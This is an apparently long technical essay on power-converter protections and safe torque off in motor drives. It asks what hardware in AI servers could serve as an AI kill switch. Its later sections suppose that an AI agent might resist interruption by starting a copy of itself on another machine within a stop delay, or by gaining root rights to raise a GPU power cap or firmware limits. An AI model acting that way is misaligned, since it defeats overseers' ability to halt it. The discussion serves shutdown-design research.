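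Both thresholds apply to current flowing towards the load. If something lifts the output above its set voltage, current flows backwards through the low-side transistor, and Renesas recommends a separate limit for that direction. De Stasi describes a worse case in which the load drags the output below ground. The inductor then has no voltage to reduce its current, which grows with every cycle, and neither the current limit nor the short-circuit protection helps.

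In a basic step-up converter, turning off the transistor doesn't stop the huge current that a shorted output draws, because the input still reaches the output through an inductor and a diode. Detecting the fault is therefore useless unless the designer adds a disconnect switch or chooses a different circuit.

### Constant current, foldback, hiccup and latch-off

The designer has to choose whether a lasting overload leaves the load partly powered or shuts it down. De Stasi illustrates the first option with a 5-volt linear regulator that can supply a 1-ampere load. Under a constant-current limit of 1.5 amperes, the output voltage falls until the load draws no more than that. A 2-ohm load receives 3 volts, and a short receives 1.5 amperes at 0 volts. With a 12-volt input, the shorted regulator dissipates 18 watts. A foldback limit reduces the allowed current as the output voltage falls. Here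 it allows only 0.5 amperes into a short, which reduces the heat to 6 watts.

Foldback can leave a healthy load unable to start. De Stasi's figures fit a ceiling of

$$I_{max}=0.5+0.2V$$

amperes at an output of V volts. The load in the example behaves like a resistor of about 1.5 ohms at low voltage and then settles at a constant 1 ampere. As the output rises from zero, the load's demand meets the ceiling at 1.1 volts and 0.72 amperes, and the voltage stays there. Above 2.5 volts the regulator could supply the load with ease, but it never gets that far.

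A foldback supply may also fail to recover after an overload ends. TDK's *There seem to be several types of overcurrent protection characteristics* advises switching the input off and on again. That wouldn't help De Stasi's load, which would reach the same current limit at the next start. De Stasi recommends a higher short-circuit current or a constant-current limit instead.

In hiccup mode, the LM43603 in De Stasi's guide stops for 5.5 milliseconds after more than 32 clock cycles at its limit, then restarts with a gradually rising output. The pause keeps the chip and circuit board cool. Bel Fuse, a maker of power supplies, says hiccup mode is perhaps the most common method now, but warns that some loads never start under it. For example, a motor that doesn't get going before the converter stops again slows down during the pause.

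Large capacitors cause a similar problem if a load drains them between bursts. Suppose a converter delivers 3 amperes for 1 millisecond and then pauses for 5.5. A load that draws more than about 0.55 amperes during the pause removes all the charge that the burst supplied. With a lighter load, the capacitors charge in steps and the system eventually starts.

| Response | During a lasting short | Loads and systems it suits | Main drawback |
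|---|---|---|---|
| Constant current | Full limit current flows | Motors and capacitors that need a brief surge | Most heat |
| Foldback | Reduced current flows | Loads that draw little at low voltage | A healthy load may not start |
| Hiccup | Short bursts, long pauses | Systems that can't send a restart signal | Motors and loaded capacitors may not start |
| Latch-off | No current flows | Systems that must stay off until told to restart, and battery systems | Someone or something has to restart it |

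*What is hiccup protection in DC/DC converters?* gives the guidance on restart signals, and Renesas recommends latch-off for battery-powered converters because repeated restarts would drain the battery. Neither criterion concerns how dangerous the fault is. A designer who expects an operator to investigate every trip has another reason to choose latch-off.

### Desaturation detection in high-power converters

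Motor drives and solar inverters switch hundreds of volts, usually with pairs of transistors in series across the supply. The transistors are often silicon IGBTs (insulated-gate bipolar transistors) or silicon carbide MOSFETs, which waste less energy. If both transistors in a pair conduct at once, they short the supply. Thangam and Qi, in *Choosing Appropriate Protection Approach for IGBT and SiC Power Modules*, name a malfunctioning controller and electrical noise as causes.

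These transistors survive a short circuit for only a few microseconds. Thangam and Qi give general figures, and EEPower's *Fast Short-Circuit Protection of SiC-MOSFETs through AC Current Sensors* gives ratings for particular parts from the chip maker Infineon.

| Transistor | Time it survives a short |
|---|---|
| Typical silicon IGBT | about 10 µs |
| Infineon IGBT7, for industrial drives, at 150 °C | 8 µs |
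| Infineon EDT2 IGBT, for cars, at 175 °C | 3 µs |
| Infineon CoolSiC silicon carbide MOSFET | 2–3 µs |

An IGBT partly protects itself because its current levels off above a certain voltage. The current in a silicon carbide MOSFET keeps rising, and the chip is smaller, so it heats faster. Thangam and Qi shorted one module of each kind. The silicon carbide module, rated at 450 amperes, peaked at 6,870 amperes, about 15 times its rating. The IGBT module, rated at 800 amperes, peaked at 2,565 amperes, about 3 times its rating. onsemi's *Short-Circuit Protection Circuit Design for High Power Modules* (2025) puts the usual multiples at up to 10 for silicon carbide and 5 to 6 for IGBTs. Both measurements fall outside those ranges, so a designer needs data for the specific module.

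Desaturation detection uses the voltage across the transistor to detect excess current. That voltage is small when the transistor is fully on, and it jumps during a short circuit. The detector is usually in the gate driver, the chip that turns the transistor on and off. While the transistor is on, the driver sends a small current through a diode into the transistor's high-voltage terminal. During a short, the higher voltage there stops the diode from conducting, and the small current charges a capacitor instead. When the capacitor's voltage reaches a threshold, the driver turns the transistor off without waiting for the controller.

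The capacitor also provides the blanking time. A transistor takes a moment to turn on fully, and until then its voltage is as high as in a fault. The blanking time is

$$t=\frac{CV}{I}=\frac{50\ \text{pF}\times 9\ \text{V}}{0.5\ \text{mA}}=0.9\ \text{microseconds}$$

with the capacitance C, threshold V and charging current I that Thangam and Qi used in their basic test circuit. They want turn-off to begin within 1 microsecond for silicon carbide and 2 for an IGBT. The board's wiring and the protective diodes can add another 10 to 25 picofarads, or 0.2 to 0.45 microseconds, which is already too much for silicon carbide. Adding 10 milliamperes of charging current made detection faster and lowered the peak current in their tests.

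The blanking time can't be zero. According to EEPower, IGBTs need several microseconds of blanking because their voltage falls slowly at turn-on. Texas Instruments says in a guide that a blanking time chosen for an IGBT is too long to protect silicon carbide devices. These devices switch faster, but the fast switching creates noise that can cause nuisance trips.

The threshold can also become wrong with age. According to *AC Power Cycling Test Setup and Condition Monitoring Tools* (2023), wear in the thin insulating layer under a transistor's gate changes the voltage across the transistor at a given current, which can cause false trips. Tracking the wear and adjusting the threshold, as the paper suggests, would keep the detector accurate, but the limit would no longer be fixed. onsemi notes that the voltage across a silicon carbide device also depends strongly on temperature, so engineers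 should check the threshold when the device is hot. Measuring the current directly avoids some of these errors, but a resistor in the main path wastes power, and magnetic sensors are bulkier and more expensive.

EEPower tested an Infineon magnetic sensor on the output of a pair of silicon carbide transistors. The threshold was 100 amperes, four times the nominal current. The circuit detected a short and turned the transistor off in about 950 nanoseconds, by which time the current had peaked at roughly 300 amperes. An 80-metre motor cable caused no nuisance trips in normal operation.

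A sensor on the output can't detect a short through both transistors, because that current never reaches it. EEPower considers such faults very rare and gives cosmic rays as an example cause. The causes that Thangam and Qi give are more worrying for protection that must work when the controller doesn't, and desaturation detection covers them.

Designers can use the margin gained from faster protection to improve efficiency instead of keeping it. Driving an IGBT7's gate at 18 volts reduces its losses but cuts the time it survives a short circuit from 8 to about 5.6 microseconds. EEPower presents the higher gate voltage as a benefit of the fast sensor, which can still act in time, but the transistor then depends more heavily on its protection.

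### Why the turn-off is slow

After such a race to detect the fault, the gate driver deliberately takes its time over turning the transistor off. The wiring has some inductance, and stopping a current quickly in an inductance produces a voltage

$$V=L\frac{dI}{dt}$$

Suppose the wiring has 10 nanohenries of inductance and carries the 6,870 amperes that Thangam and Qi measured. Stopping this current in 100 nanoseconds would add 687 volts. On an 800-volt supply, a transistor rated at 1,200 volts would be exposed to almost 1,500 volts. Stopping the current over one microsecond instead would reduce the added voltage to 69 volts.

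A soft turn-off drains the gate with a small, constant current. A two-level turn-off first holds the gate at an intermediate voltage, which should reduce the current through the transistor before the final step. In Thangam and Qi's silicon carbide test, the driver held the gate at about 9 volts for a microsecond, but the module kept conducting the full short-circuit current, and the transistor absorbed more energy than with a soft turn-off.

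onsemi describes the same trade-off, since every slow turn-off prolongs the short. At 800 volts and 6,870 amperes, the transistor would be dissipating 5.5 megawatts, or 5.5 joules per microsecond. Another onsemi remedy is a clamp that turns the transistor partly back on when its voltage gets too high. This limits the spike but heats the transistor further.

Even a clean turn-off leaves energy in the circuit. In the test equipment that *AC Power Cycling Test Setup and Condition Monitoring Tools* describes, inductor current keeps flowing after a trip and charges the supply's capacitors, possibly to a damaging voltage. The designers fitted a varistor, a component that conducts heavily above a certain voltage, to absorb the surge.

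### Thermal shutdown

A converter can overheat without exceeding any current limit, for instance if its cooling fails. Many power chips therefore contain a temperature sensor and a circuit that turns the transistor off above a threshold. *TherMos3, a tool for 3D electrothermal simulation of Smart Power Mosfets* (Buonaiuto, Irace and colleagues, 2007) describes this kind of thermal shutdown in a switch for car lamps and small motors. Lamps and motors draw a large current when they start, so the designers didn't want a high current to trip the switch. Instead, a limiter holds the current at 10 amperes. A lasting short across the 12-volt battery then heats the chip with 120 watts until the thermal shutdown turns the switch off.

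The shutdown turns the transistor off at one temperature and turns it on again only when the sensor has cooled to a lower one. Without this gap, called hysteresis, the transistor would switch on and off rapidly around a single temperature. The switch recovers by itself when the short disappears, but until then it keeps heating and cooling. Buonaiuto and colleagues note that this can fatigue the metal, and Renesas gives the same reason for adding hiccup mode or latch-off to a converter. An AI chip can also slow down in steps as it gets hotter.

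The sensor measures only its own temperature, and the hottest part of the chip may be elsewhere. Košel, Sleik and Glavanovics (2008), in *Transient Non-linear Thermal FEM Simulation of Smart Power Switches*, examined two power switches for cars whose sensors sit in a cutout inside the power transistor. When heated slowly with almost no load, the switches shut down at 170.5 and 172.2 °C. The researchers then shorted the outputs, recorded the power until shutdown, and used those measurements in a simulation of the chip.

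On the first switch, the simulated temperature ranged from 163 to 175 °C along a sensor 84 micrometres long. On the second, it ranged from 174 to 188 °C along a sensor 250 micrometres long. The average along each sensor was within 3% of the measured threshold, so the shutdown circuits worked as intended despite the variation along each sensor. During a short circuit, however, even a sensor inside the power transistor measures only the average temperature of its immediate surroundings.

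The error grows with the sensor's distance from the hot spot, because heat takes time to spread and the delay rises with the square of the distance. The formulas that Košel and colleagues use for silicon give a delay at 400 kelvin of roughly 0.2 milliseconds over 0.1 millimetres and 18 milliseconds over 1 millimetre. Buonaiuto and colleagues simulated a chip about 2 millimetres across with its sensor deliberately placed far from the hot spot. The sensor turned the transistor off at the right reading, but the hottest part had already passed the shutdown temperature. Lowering the threshold would help, but the protection would then also trip when the whole chip is evenly warm and in no danger.

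Silicon also conducts heat less well as it gets hotter. In Košel and colleagues' simulation of the first switch, the peak temperature rose by 1.67 degrees per watt at 1 watt and 2.11 degrees per watt at 100 watts. An engineer who used the lower figure for a 100-watt fault would underestimate the rise by 44 degrees.

Thermal protection has less time to act because chip makers have shrunk the silicon. Buonaiuto and colleagues report that the area needed for a given resistance had shrunk tenfold in ten years. The short-circuit current couldn't shrink with it, because it has to exceed the starting current of the lamp or motor, so the same fault produced ten times as much heat per unit of area.

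### Limits in components and limits in registers

The laboratory converters from imperix keep fixed thresholds in the power modules and programmable ones in the controller. Many newer converter chips combine the two. A fast comparator still ends the pulse, but its threshold comes from a register, a small memory that software can write to. Firmware, the updatable software that runs a device's low-level functions, often writes the value over PMBus, a standard digital connection for power supplies.

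A limit set by a resistor on the circuit board may still be adjustable. In the TPS546D24S, a server converter, the designer can choose the overcurrent limit with two resistors, so that the converter powers up safely without any program (Texas Instruments, 2023). The resistors set the default value of a register. In a related chip, the TPS546B25W, the same register takes its starting value from memory or from the resistors and can be updated during operation (Texas Instruments, 2025).

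A fixed threshold may not be enough either. In the TPS546B24S from Texas Instruments (2023), the thermal shutdown temperature is fixed inside the chip, but software can set the response to shut down, restart or ignore. Under "ignore", the transistors keep switching above that temperature. Software can therefore keep the detector from stopping the transistors, even though the detector still works and its threshold hasn't changed.

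| Protection | Source of the threshold | How software can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| LM5168E peak current limit | Built in, 0.42 A | It can't |
| TPS546B24S thermal shutdown | Fixed inside the chip | By setting the response to "ignore" |
| TPS546B25W overcurrent limit | Resistors or memory at start-up | By writing a new value during operation |
| TPS546B24A high-side current limit | 1.5 times a register value | By raising that value |
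| Infineon sensor in EEPower's test | Rewritable memory, 0.5 to 2.5 times nominal current | By raising it within that range |

The TPS546B24A, from Texas Instruments (2020), ends each pulse in hardware, cycle by cycle, but software may still be able to change the limit. Similarly, the output of EEPower's sensor goes through a simple logic gate that blocks the pulses to the gate driver, so no program can delay a trip, but a program with access to the sensor's memory could change the current that triggers it.

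Several programmable limits may also be vulnerable to the same fault. Processors that need hundreds of amperes get them from several step-down stages in parallel, called phases. The TPS53676 from Texas Instruments has one limit for the total current, adjustable up to 1,023 amperes, and a cycle-by-cycle limit for each phase, adjustable from 17 to 130 amperes. Software sets both with the same PMBus command, which it addresses either to all phases together or to the single-phase limit. One faulty routine could therefore raise both limits. Setting each limit with a separate resistor would avoid this common-cause failure. Software can also set the response to excess total current to "ignore". The same company's TPS536C9T, intended for uses that include hardware accelerators, also has a programmable limit for each phase.

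Setting the current limit in a register lets one chip serve many boards. Texas Instruments recommends setting the TPS53676's phase limit 30 to 50% above the expected peak. If six phases share 240 amperes, each carries 40, so the limit should be between 52 and 60. That is sensible for the inductor in the earlier example, which saturates at 70 amperes, but firmware could raise the limit to 130, almost twice the saturation current.

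Texas Instruments added write protection and a passkey to the TPS546D24S to guard against malicious access over PMBus. This protection is only partial, because a program that has the passkey can still change the limit. To protect against the firmware itself, a designer could choose an inductor and transistors that survive the highest value the register accepts, or add a second comparator with a resistor-set threshold and its own connection to the transistor. Firmware can't adjust this comparator or disable its response to a fault.

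## Safe torque off, the certified stop function in motor drives

Safe torque off (STO) stops a motor when an external signal disappears, for instance because someone has opened a machine's guard door. It measures nothing itself, unlike the protections described so far, which act on a measured voltage, current or temperature. It works whatever the drive's controller is doing, and it is the converter function closest to a kill switch. According to a Texas Instruments design guide, the standard that covers STO, IEC 61800-5-2, requires it to keep torque-producing power away from the motor. The drive itself stays powered and its controller keeps running.

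### Why blocking the pulses stops the motor

A motor drive switches six transistors in sequence to turn direct current into three alternating currents, which together create the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. *Safe Torque Off*, a guide from the drive maker Control Techniques, explains that an ordinary induction motor produces no torque without this switching. Failed transistors can't produce the sequence by accident. If two of them short-circuit, direct current flows into the motor until a fuse or breaker opens, but the field doesn't rotate. A permanent-magnet motor may jerk once to align with the field, turning by up to 360 degrees divided by its number of poles, or 45 degrees for an eight-pole motor.

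Before STO, designers used contactors to disconnect the motor from its supply. A contactor can weld shut, so they put two in series and monitored both. Opening them while a drive is delivering low-frequency current can draw a sustained arc, and Control Techniques warns that this could weld both at once, a common-cause failure.

Turning off the transistors avoids the arc, but the designer has to decide where to block the pulses. Blocking them in the microprocessors that generate them is a poor choice, because it is hard to prove that such complex hardware and software will stop the pulses in every failure. A simple logic gate after the processor removes the software from the path, but its failures are as likely to be unsafe as safe. Control Techniques instead uses the STO input to power the light-emitting diodes that carry the pulses across an insulating barrier to the transistors. Without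 that input, the diodes emit no light, so the pulses can't reach the transistors even if the processor keeps generating them.

A cut wire, a loose connector or a failed 24-volt supply therefore has the same effect as a deliberate stop. The remaining danger is a stray voltage that keeps the input on. Control Techniques states that no single fault inside its drive can enable the motor, but a single fault in the external wiring could. The company recommends shielded or separate wiring, or a second channel.

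### Two channels and their test pulses

Texas Instruments' *Overview STO Concept TIDA-01599* describes a circuit with two channels, each with its own 24-volt input. The first channel cuts the supply to the logic side of the six gate drivers, one for each transistor, and the second cuts the supply to the side that drives the transistors. Losing either supply turns all six transistors off. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) explains that in this kind of "one out of two" arrangement, a stop request on either channel is enough. In Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*, one channel instead disconnects the high-side transistors and the other disconnects the low-side ones.

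A channel that has failed in the "on" position causes no symptoms, because the motor runs normally and the other channel can still stop it. Test pulses reveal the fault before the second channel fails too. In the Texas Instruments design, the external safety controller interrupts each 24-volt signal for less than a millisecond at a time. A filter prevents these gaps from stopping the motor, and a microcontroller checks that they arrive. If none arrives for more than 4 milliseconds, the microcontroller treats the input as stuck and shuts the drive down. It also turns off each channel's power switch for 200 microseconds and checks that the switch's output drops, while a capacitor keeps the gate drivers' logic supply up.

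The software on this microcontroller can't override a stop request, because each power switch turns on only when the STO input and the microcontroller both permit it. A bug in the software could still stop the motor unnecessarily or miss a fault. On some of the converter chips with programmable limits, by contrast, software can set the response to a fault to "ignore".

If both channels fail in the "on" position, the motor keeps running even when both inputs are at zero. Texas Instruments relies on the diagnostics to catch the first failure in time and leaves the analysis of common-cause failures to whoever builds the drive.

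The filter also delays a real stop. Control Techniques allows up to 20 milliseconds for its drives to respond. ABB's *Safe torque off function (+Q967)*, a guide from another drive maker, gives a typical response time of 2 milliseconds for the STO hardware alone and 52 milliseconds with a typical safety relay added. These delays would be too long to protect a shorted transistor, which survives for microseconds, but STO protects people from moving machinery.

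Drives respond differently when the signal returns. A newer ABB drive needs a new start command after a stop, according to its manual, but may start by itself if the mains fails and comes back while a start signal is still on. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* says that on some of the company's drives, the motor may restart as soon as the inputs are live again, depending on the settings. After an internal fault, however, the company's drives latch by locking the pulses permanently, according to its *Safety concept*.

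### No isolation, no brake and no grip on a hanging load

Schneider Electric warns that STO leaves mains voltage and internal DC voltage present in the drive, so a technician has to isolate the drive before touching its electrical parts. Cutting the mains instead would not stop the motor any sooner because, as ABB points out in a 2015 application note, the drive's capacitors can keep powering the motor for a while.

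STO also does not brake the motor, so a heavy flywheel may coast for a long time. The risk is greater with a hoist, because gravity can move the load once the torque disappears. Even a hoist with a holding brake may let the load drop a little, since STO acts at once and the brake takes time to engage. Schneider Electric suggests a separate service brake for such machines.

Control Techniques also warns against confusing STO with an emergency stop. STO belongs in interlocks against hazards the designer foresaw, such as a person opening a guard, whereas an emergency stop lets an operator respond to unforeseen ones. An emergency stop generally has to be independent of any complex control, and some rules require it to use electromechanical switches that physically disconnect the power, so STO does not meet those rules. An AI kill switch would also need to deal with unforeseen hazards, so the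 stricter emergency stop requirements are the relevant ones.

### Stop categories

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power. ABB matches each category to a drive function.

| Category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motor goes off immediately | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The drive brings the machine to a halt under power, then power goes off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
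| 2 | The drive brings the machine to a halt and power stays on | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

Category 1 suits a machine that would be dangerous if it coasted. In ABB's application note, when a guard opens, a safety relay signals the drive to brake and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the relay removes the STO signal, whether or not the motor has stopped. *Protective stop and emergency stop* gives this delay as about one second on one ABB robot controller.

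ABB allows the braking commands to travel over a network with no safety rating because the relay will cut the power in any case. An untrusted controller can therefore carry out the orderly part of the stop, as long as it can't extend the deadline and the machine can't do unacceptable harm before then.

In category 2, a safety controller monitors the motor's position through a dedicated sensor. If the motor fails to stop in time, or moves afterwards, the controller triggers STO. Schneider Electric's *STO* describes STO as the final fallback for a drive's other safety functions.

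### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function is, from 1 to 4. For functions that people rarely need, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function doesn't work when called upon. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training presentation on the general standard IEC 61508, gives these bands:

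| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

If demands come more than once a year, as they do for many guard doors, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 3 then corresponds to a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per hour. Strictly, a SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to actuator, so a drive on its own has only a "SIL capability".

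The important failures are both dangerous and undetected, such as a switch stuck on that the diagnostics miss. They stay hidden until a proof test, a periodic check meant to find such failures so they can be repaired. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, therefore average the probability of being in a failed state over the interval between proof tests.

Suppose that one channel has a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years, and that a technician tests it every year. At a time t after a test, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when the result is small. It rises in a straight line from zero to λT over the test interval T of 8,760 hours, so the average is half the final value:

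$$PFD_1=\frac{\lambda T}{2}=\frac{10^{-6}\times 8{,}760}{2}\approx 4.4\times10^{-3}$$

The channel would fail on about one demand in 230, which is in the SIL 2 band.

With two independent channels, both have to fail. The probability at time t is (λt)², and NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* shows that this averages (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ here. That would be in the SIL 4 band. But real channels share a circuit board, a supply, a temperature and a designer. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the fraction of failures that disable both channels. The formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* becomes, with perfect tests and a β of 5%:

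$$PFD_2=\frac{(1-\beta)^2(\lambda T)^2}{3}+\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}\approx 0.23\times10^{-4}+2.19\times10^{-4}\approx 2.4\times10^{-4}$$

Adding the second channel makes the function about 18 times less likely to fail. It would be 170 times less likely to fail if the two channels were fully independent, but some causes can disable both at once, and these account for 90% of the remaining probability of failure.

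| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, yearly test, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Three channels, any of which can stop the motor, yearly test, β = 5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| One channel, monthly test | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| One channel, yearly test that finds 85% of failures, after ten years | 1.03 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

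A third channel barely helps if the fraction of failures that the channels share stays the same, and this would also be true of redundant off-switch blocks on an AI chip. Testing a single channel every month helps almost as much as adding a second one. A poor test does a lot of harm, because the failures it misses accumulate throughout the equipment's service life. The 85% comes from the 61508 Association's example of a shutdown valve whose yearly test doesn't check for leaks.

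β is the most important number and the hardest to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that after almost five decades of analysis, the field has no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. Engineers typically pick the most conservative value without a proper evaluation, according to the 61508 Association, though this at least errs on the safe side.

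ABB's figures for its newer drive suggest a similar pattern. The probability that STO fails on demand is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a full proof test every five years and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with one every ten. Doubling the interval about doubles the probability, which would quadruple if the only risk were two independent failures.

The lower of those figures is in the SIL 4 band, but ABB claims only SIL 3, the highest level in machinery standards. A drive's level also depends on how well the manufacturer guards against design mistakes, which failure rates don't measure. Control Techniques says this is why nobody can build a SIL 3 system by adding redundant channels to a drive whose STO is only SIL 2. ABB requires a new validation test after every firmware update, even though no firmware setting can disable its STO.

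The drive is only one part of the safety system. The 61508 Association gives an example calculation for a pressure protection system with three sensors, redundant logic and two valves. The total probability of failure is 1.29 × 10⁻³. The valves contribute 81% of it and the logic less than 1%, which supports HSE's remark that actuators, such as valves, are often the least reliable part. When the calculation assumes imperfect tests and a larger allowance for failures with shared causes among the sensors and logic, the system's risk reduction factor falls from 777 to 295.

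### What an AI equivalent would need

For STO, the safe state is a motor without torque. The EU's AI Act requires a way to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that legal instruments rarely specify what that state is. For a single accelerator, it could be a chip that computes nothing, which a designer might achieve by blocking its clock or data while leaving the power on. Like the inverter, the chip does nothing useful without a continuous stream of correctly timed signals.

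The safe state is harder to define for the system around the chip. Another copy of the model may be running elsewhere. The model may also be halfway through changing a hospital's records or adjusting a chemical plant, in which case an immediate stop could be dangerous, as removing torque from a hoist can be. A category 1 stop would give the software time to save its work and hand over control, and an independent timer would halt the chip whether or not the software had finished. In a drive, the designer can calculate how far the motor could turn before the timer runs out, but an AI agent's actions in that time are harder to bound. Perez stresses that a capable agent might act strategically against the interruption. It could use even one second to start a copy of itself on another machine. A controlled stop therefore suits a faulty AI system better than one suspected of resisting.

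An AI stop would also need a demand that engineers can test. To test STO, a technician opens the circuit, checks that the motor won't start, and repeats the check on each channel separately. An accelerator that halts on a signal could undergo the same test. But if the demand is dangerous behaviour by the model, a full test would have to reproduce that behaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. Engineers could measure how many known examples the detector catches, but they couldn't reliably estimate the test's coverage. The table shows how much can depend on that estimate.

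Failure data would be the third requirement. Control Techniques can calculate failure rates because its STO circuit uses simple parts with long records. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes failure rates for a standard emergency-stop chain, but says that a valid rating for its own robot would need data on the specific devices installed. A halt circuit on a chip could eventually acquire such a record, but a learned detector is much further from having one. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, contrasts the 80 to 99% accuracy typically sought from AI models with the SIL 4 limit of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The two figures measure different things, but a detector that missed one dangerous event in a hundred would on its own limit the whole function to SIL 1.

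One way around this is to keep the learned part out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses AI to show operators where leaking gas may spread, while a conventional, independent system handles the emergency shutdown. That works because an ordinary sensor can detect hydrogen, but no equally simple sensor exists for a dangerous computation.

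All of these calculations assume that parts fail at random. ABB states that its STO function is "ineffective against deliberate sabotage or misuse". In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to try to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The 114-year figure for a switch sticking doesn't apply to attackers, who can cause failures deliberately. If two channels have the same design, a method that defeats one will probably defeat the other, so β, the fraction of failures that affect both channels, is closer to 100% than to 5%, and the second channel adds almost no protection against an attacker.

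## The protections already in an AI server

An AI server already contains circuits that can slow a GPU or cut its power, regardless of what program the GPU is running. These circuits protect the chips and wiring, but they sit where a kill switch would have to act, so a designer might hope to use them for both purposes.

The currents beside the chip are very large. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a study of energy use in AI inference, gives the power rating of NVIDIA's B200 accelerator as 1,000 watts. If all of that power reached the chip at 0.8 volts, the current would be 1,250 amperes.

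### The regulators beside the chip

No single transistor switches 1,250 amperes, so the converter splits the current across many parallel phases. Infineon's *XDPE1A2G7B-0000 Digital dual loop 16-phase controller* describes a chip for NVIDIA AI servers that runs up to 16 phases. If all 16 shared the current equally, each would carry about 78 amperes.

onsemi's *NCP81610* (2024), the data sheet of an eight-phase controller for graphics cards, gives actual thresholds. The controller meets an NVIDIA specification and checks the current in each phase on every switching cycle, which lasts between 0.8 and 4 microseconds. A resistor on the board sets the limit. The overvoltage protection acts when the output is at least 0.5 volts above its target, after a delay of 5 microseconds, and an undervoltage protection with the same delay acts at 0.4 volts below. The controller also shuts down if its own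 temperature reaches about 155 °C.

The overvoltage threshold is surprisingly high for a modern chip. With a target of 0.8 volts, it is at least 1.3 volts, or 163% of normal. Analog Devices' rule for low-voltage logic puts the absolute maximum at 110 to 150% of normal, which would be 0.88 to 1.2 volts for this chip. The voltage would then pass the chip's limit before the protection acted, although a particular GPU may tolerate more. The threshold also moves with the target, which the processor normally sets with a digital signal. If a fault raised the target to 1.2 volts, the threshold would rise to at least 1.7 volts. Laboratory supplies whose threshold follows the programmed output have the same weakness.

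Software can probably change many of these limits. onsemi's controller can be configured through a digital interface, so its resistor may set only a starting value, as on some Texas Instruments parts. Infineon's controller and the Texas Instruments TPS53676, which suits accelerator cards, both take commands over PMBus and keep their settings in internal memory. Analog Devices lists programmable configuration, overcurrent protection and password protection for a controller that can supply up to 2,500 amperes. The designer of a board like these chooses the thresholds, but whoever controls the firmware may be able to change them.

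### Slowdown, shutdown and the power brake

A GPU works in step with a clock signal, so slowing the clock reduces both its heat and the work it does. NVIDIA documents several temperatures at which its GPUs respond. *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, a forum thread, includes a contributor's list of these thresholds for the A4000, a workstation card.

| Temperature | Response |
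|---|---|
| 90 °C | Target that the card tries to hold under load |
| 98 °C | Software lowers the clock |
| 100 °C | Hardware lowers the clock |
| 103 °C | The GPU shuts down |

Only five degrees separate the first slowdown from the shutdown. The contributor also reported hardware slowdowns at a displayed temperature of 90 °C, ten degrees below the expected point, possibly because the hottest part of the card was away from the sensor, a common problem with thermal sensors.

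NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, lets an administrator change the target temperature but not the slowdown or shutdown temperature. Those two are the closest thing on the chip to fixed limits, though firmware may still be able to alter them. AMD says its Instinct accelerators also lower their clocks to stay within power and thermal limits.

The hardware slowdown is abrupt, cutting the core clock by a factor of two or more, according to NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*. Heat can trigger it, and so can a sudden excess of power, in what NVIDIA calls Fast Trigger protection. The third trigger is the power brake, a signal from outside the GPU, for example from a server's power supply when it has a problem.

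Like the remote input on a crowbar chip, the power brake lets outside equipment intervene whatever the GPU is computing. A kill switch could send the same signal, but the GPU would only slow down. The brake is also not fail-safe. It acts when a signal arrives, unlike safe torque off, which acts when its signal disappears, so a broken wire would presumably leave the GPU at full speed.

A power cap is gentler and easier to change. Software lowers the clock whenever the GPU draws more than a set number of watts. A user with root (full administrator) rights can set the cap anywhere between the minimum and maximum that the GPU reports. Anyone who can lower the cap to restrain a program can also raise it, and so can the program if it gains root rights.

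### Electronic fuses and breakers

An electronic fuse is a transistor in series with a board's supply, with a circuit that turns it off when the current gets too high. It typically reacts to a short circuit within microseconds. A circuit breaker opens mechanically, which takes from a few milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, according to imperix. Engineers choose a breaker's rating to suit the wiring. Software can't change the trip point of a simple breaker, though some larger breakers have electronic trip units with adjustable settings.

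The farther these devices are from the chip, the less selective they are. If one GPU drew 500 watts too much, the load on a 330-kilowatt rack would rise by 0.15%, far too little to trip the rack's breaker. If the breaker did trip, it would stop every GPU in the rack.

| Protection | Who sets the threshold | Speed | Can software change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator current limit | Board designer | Within a switching cycle on onsemi's controller | Often, over PMBus |
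| Regulator overvoltage trip | Controller maker or board designer | 5 µs on onsemi's controller | It follows the target voltage on onsemi's controller |
| Thermal slowdown and shutdown in hardware | GPU maker | No figure in NVIDIA's manual | nvidia-smi has no command for it |
| Power brake | Maker of the equipment that sends the signal | No figure in NVIDIA's manual | Depends on that equipment |
| Power cap | Administrator, within the GPU's range | No figure in NVIDIA's manual | Yes |
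| Electronic fuse | Board designer | Microseconds in a short circuit | Depends on the part |
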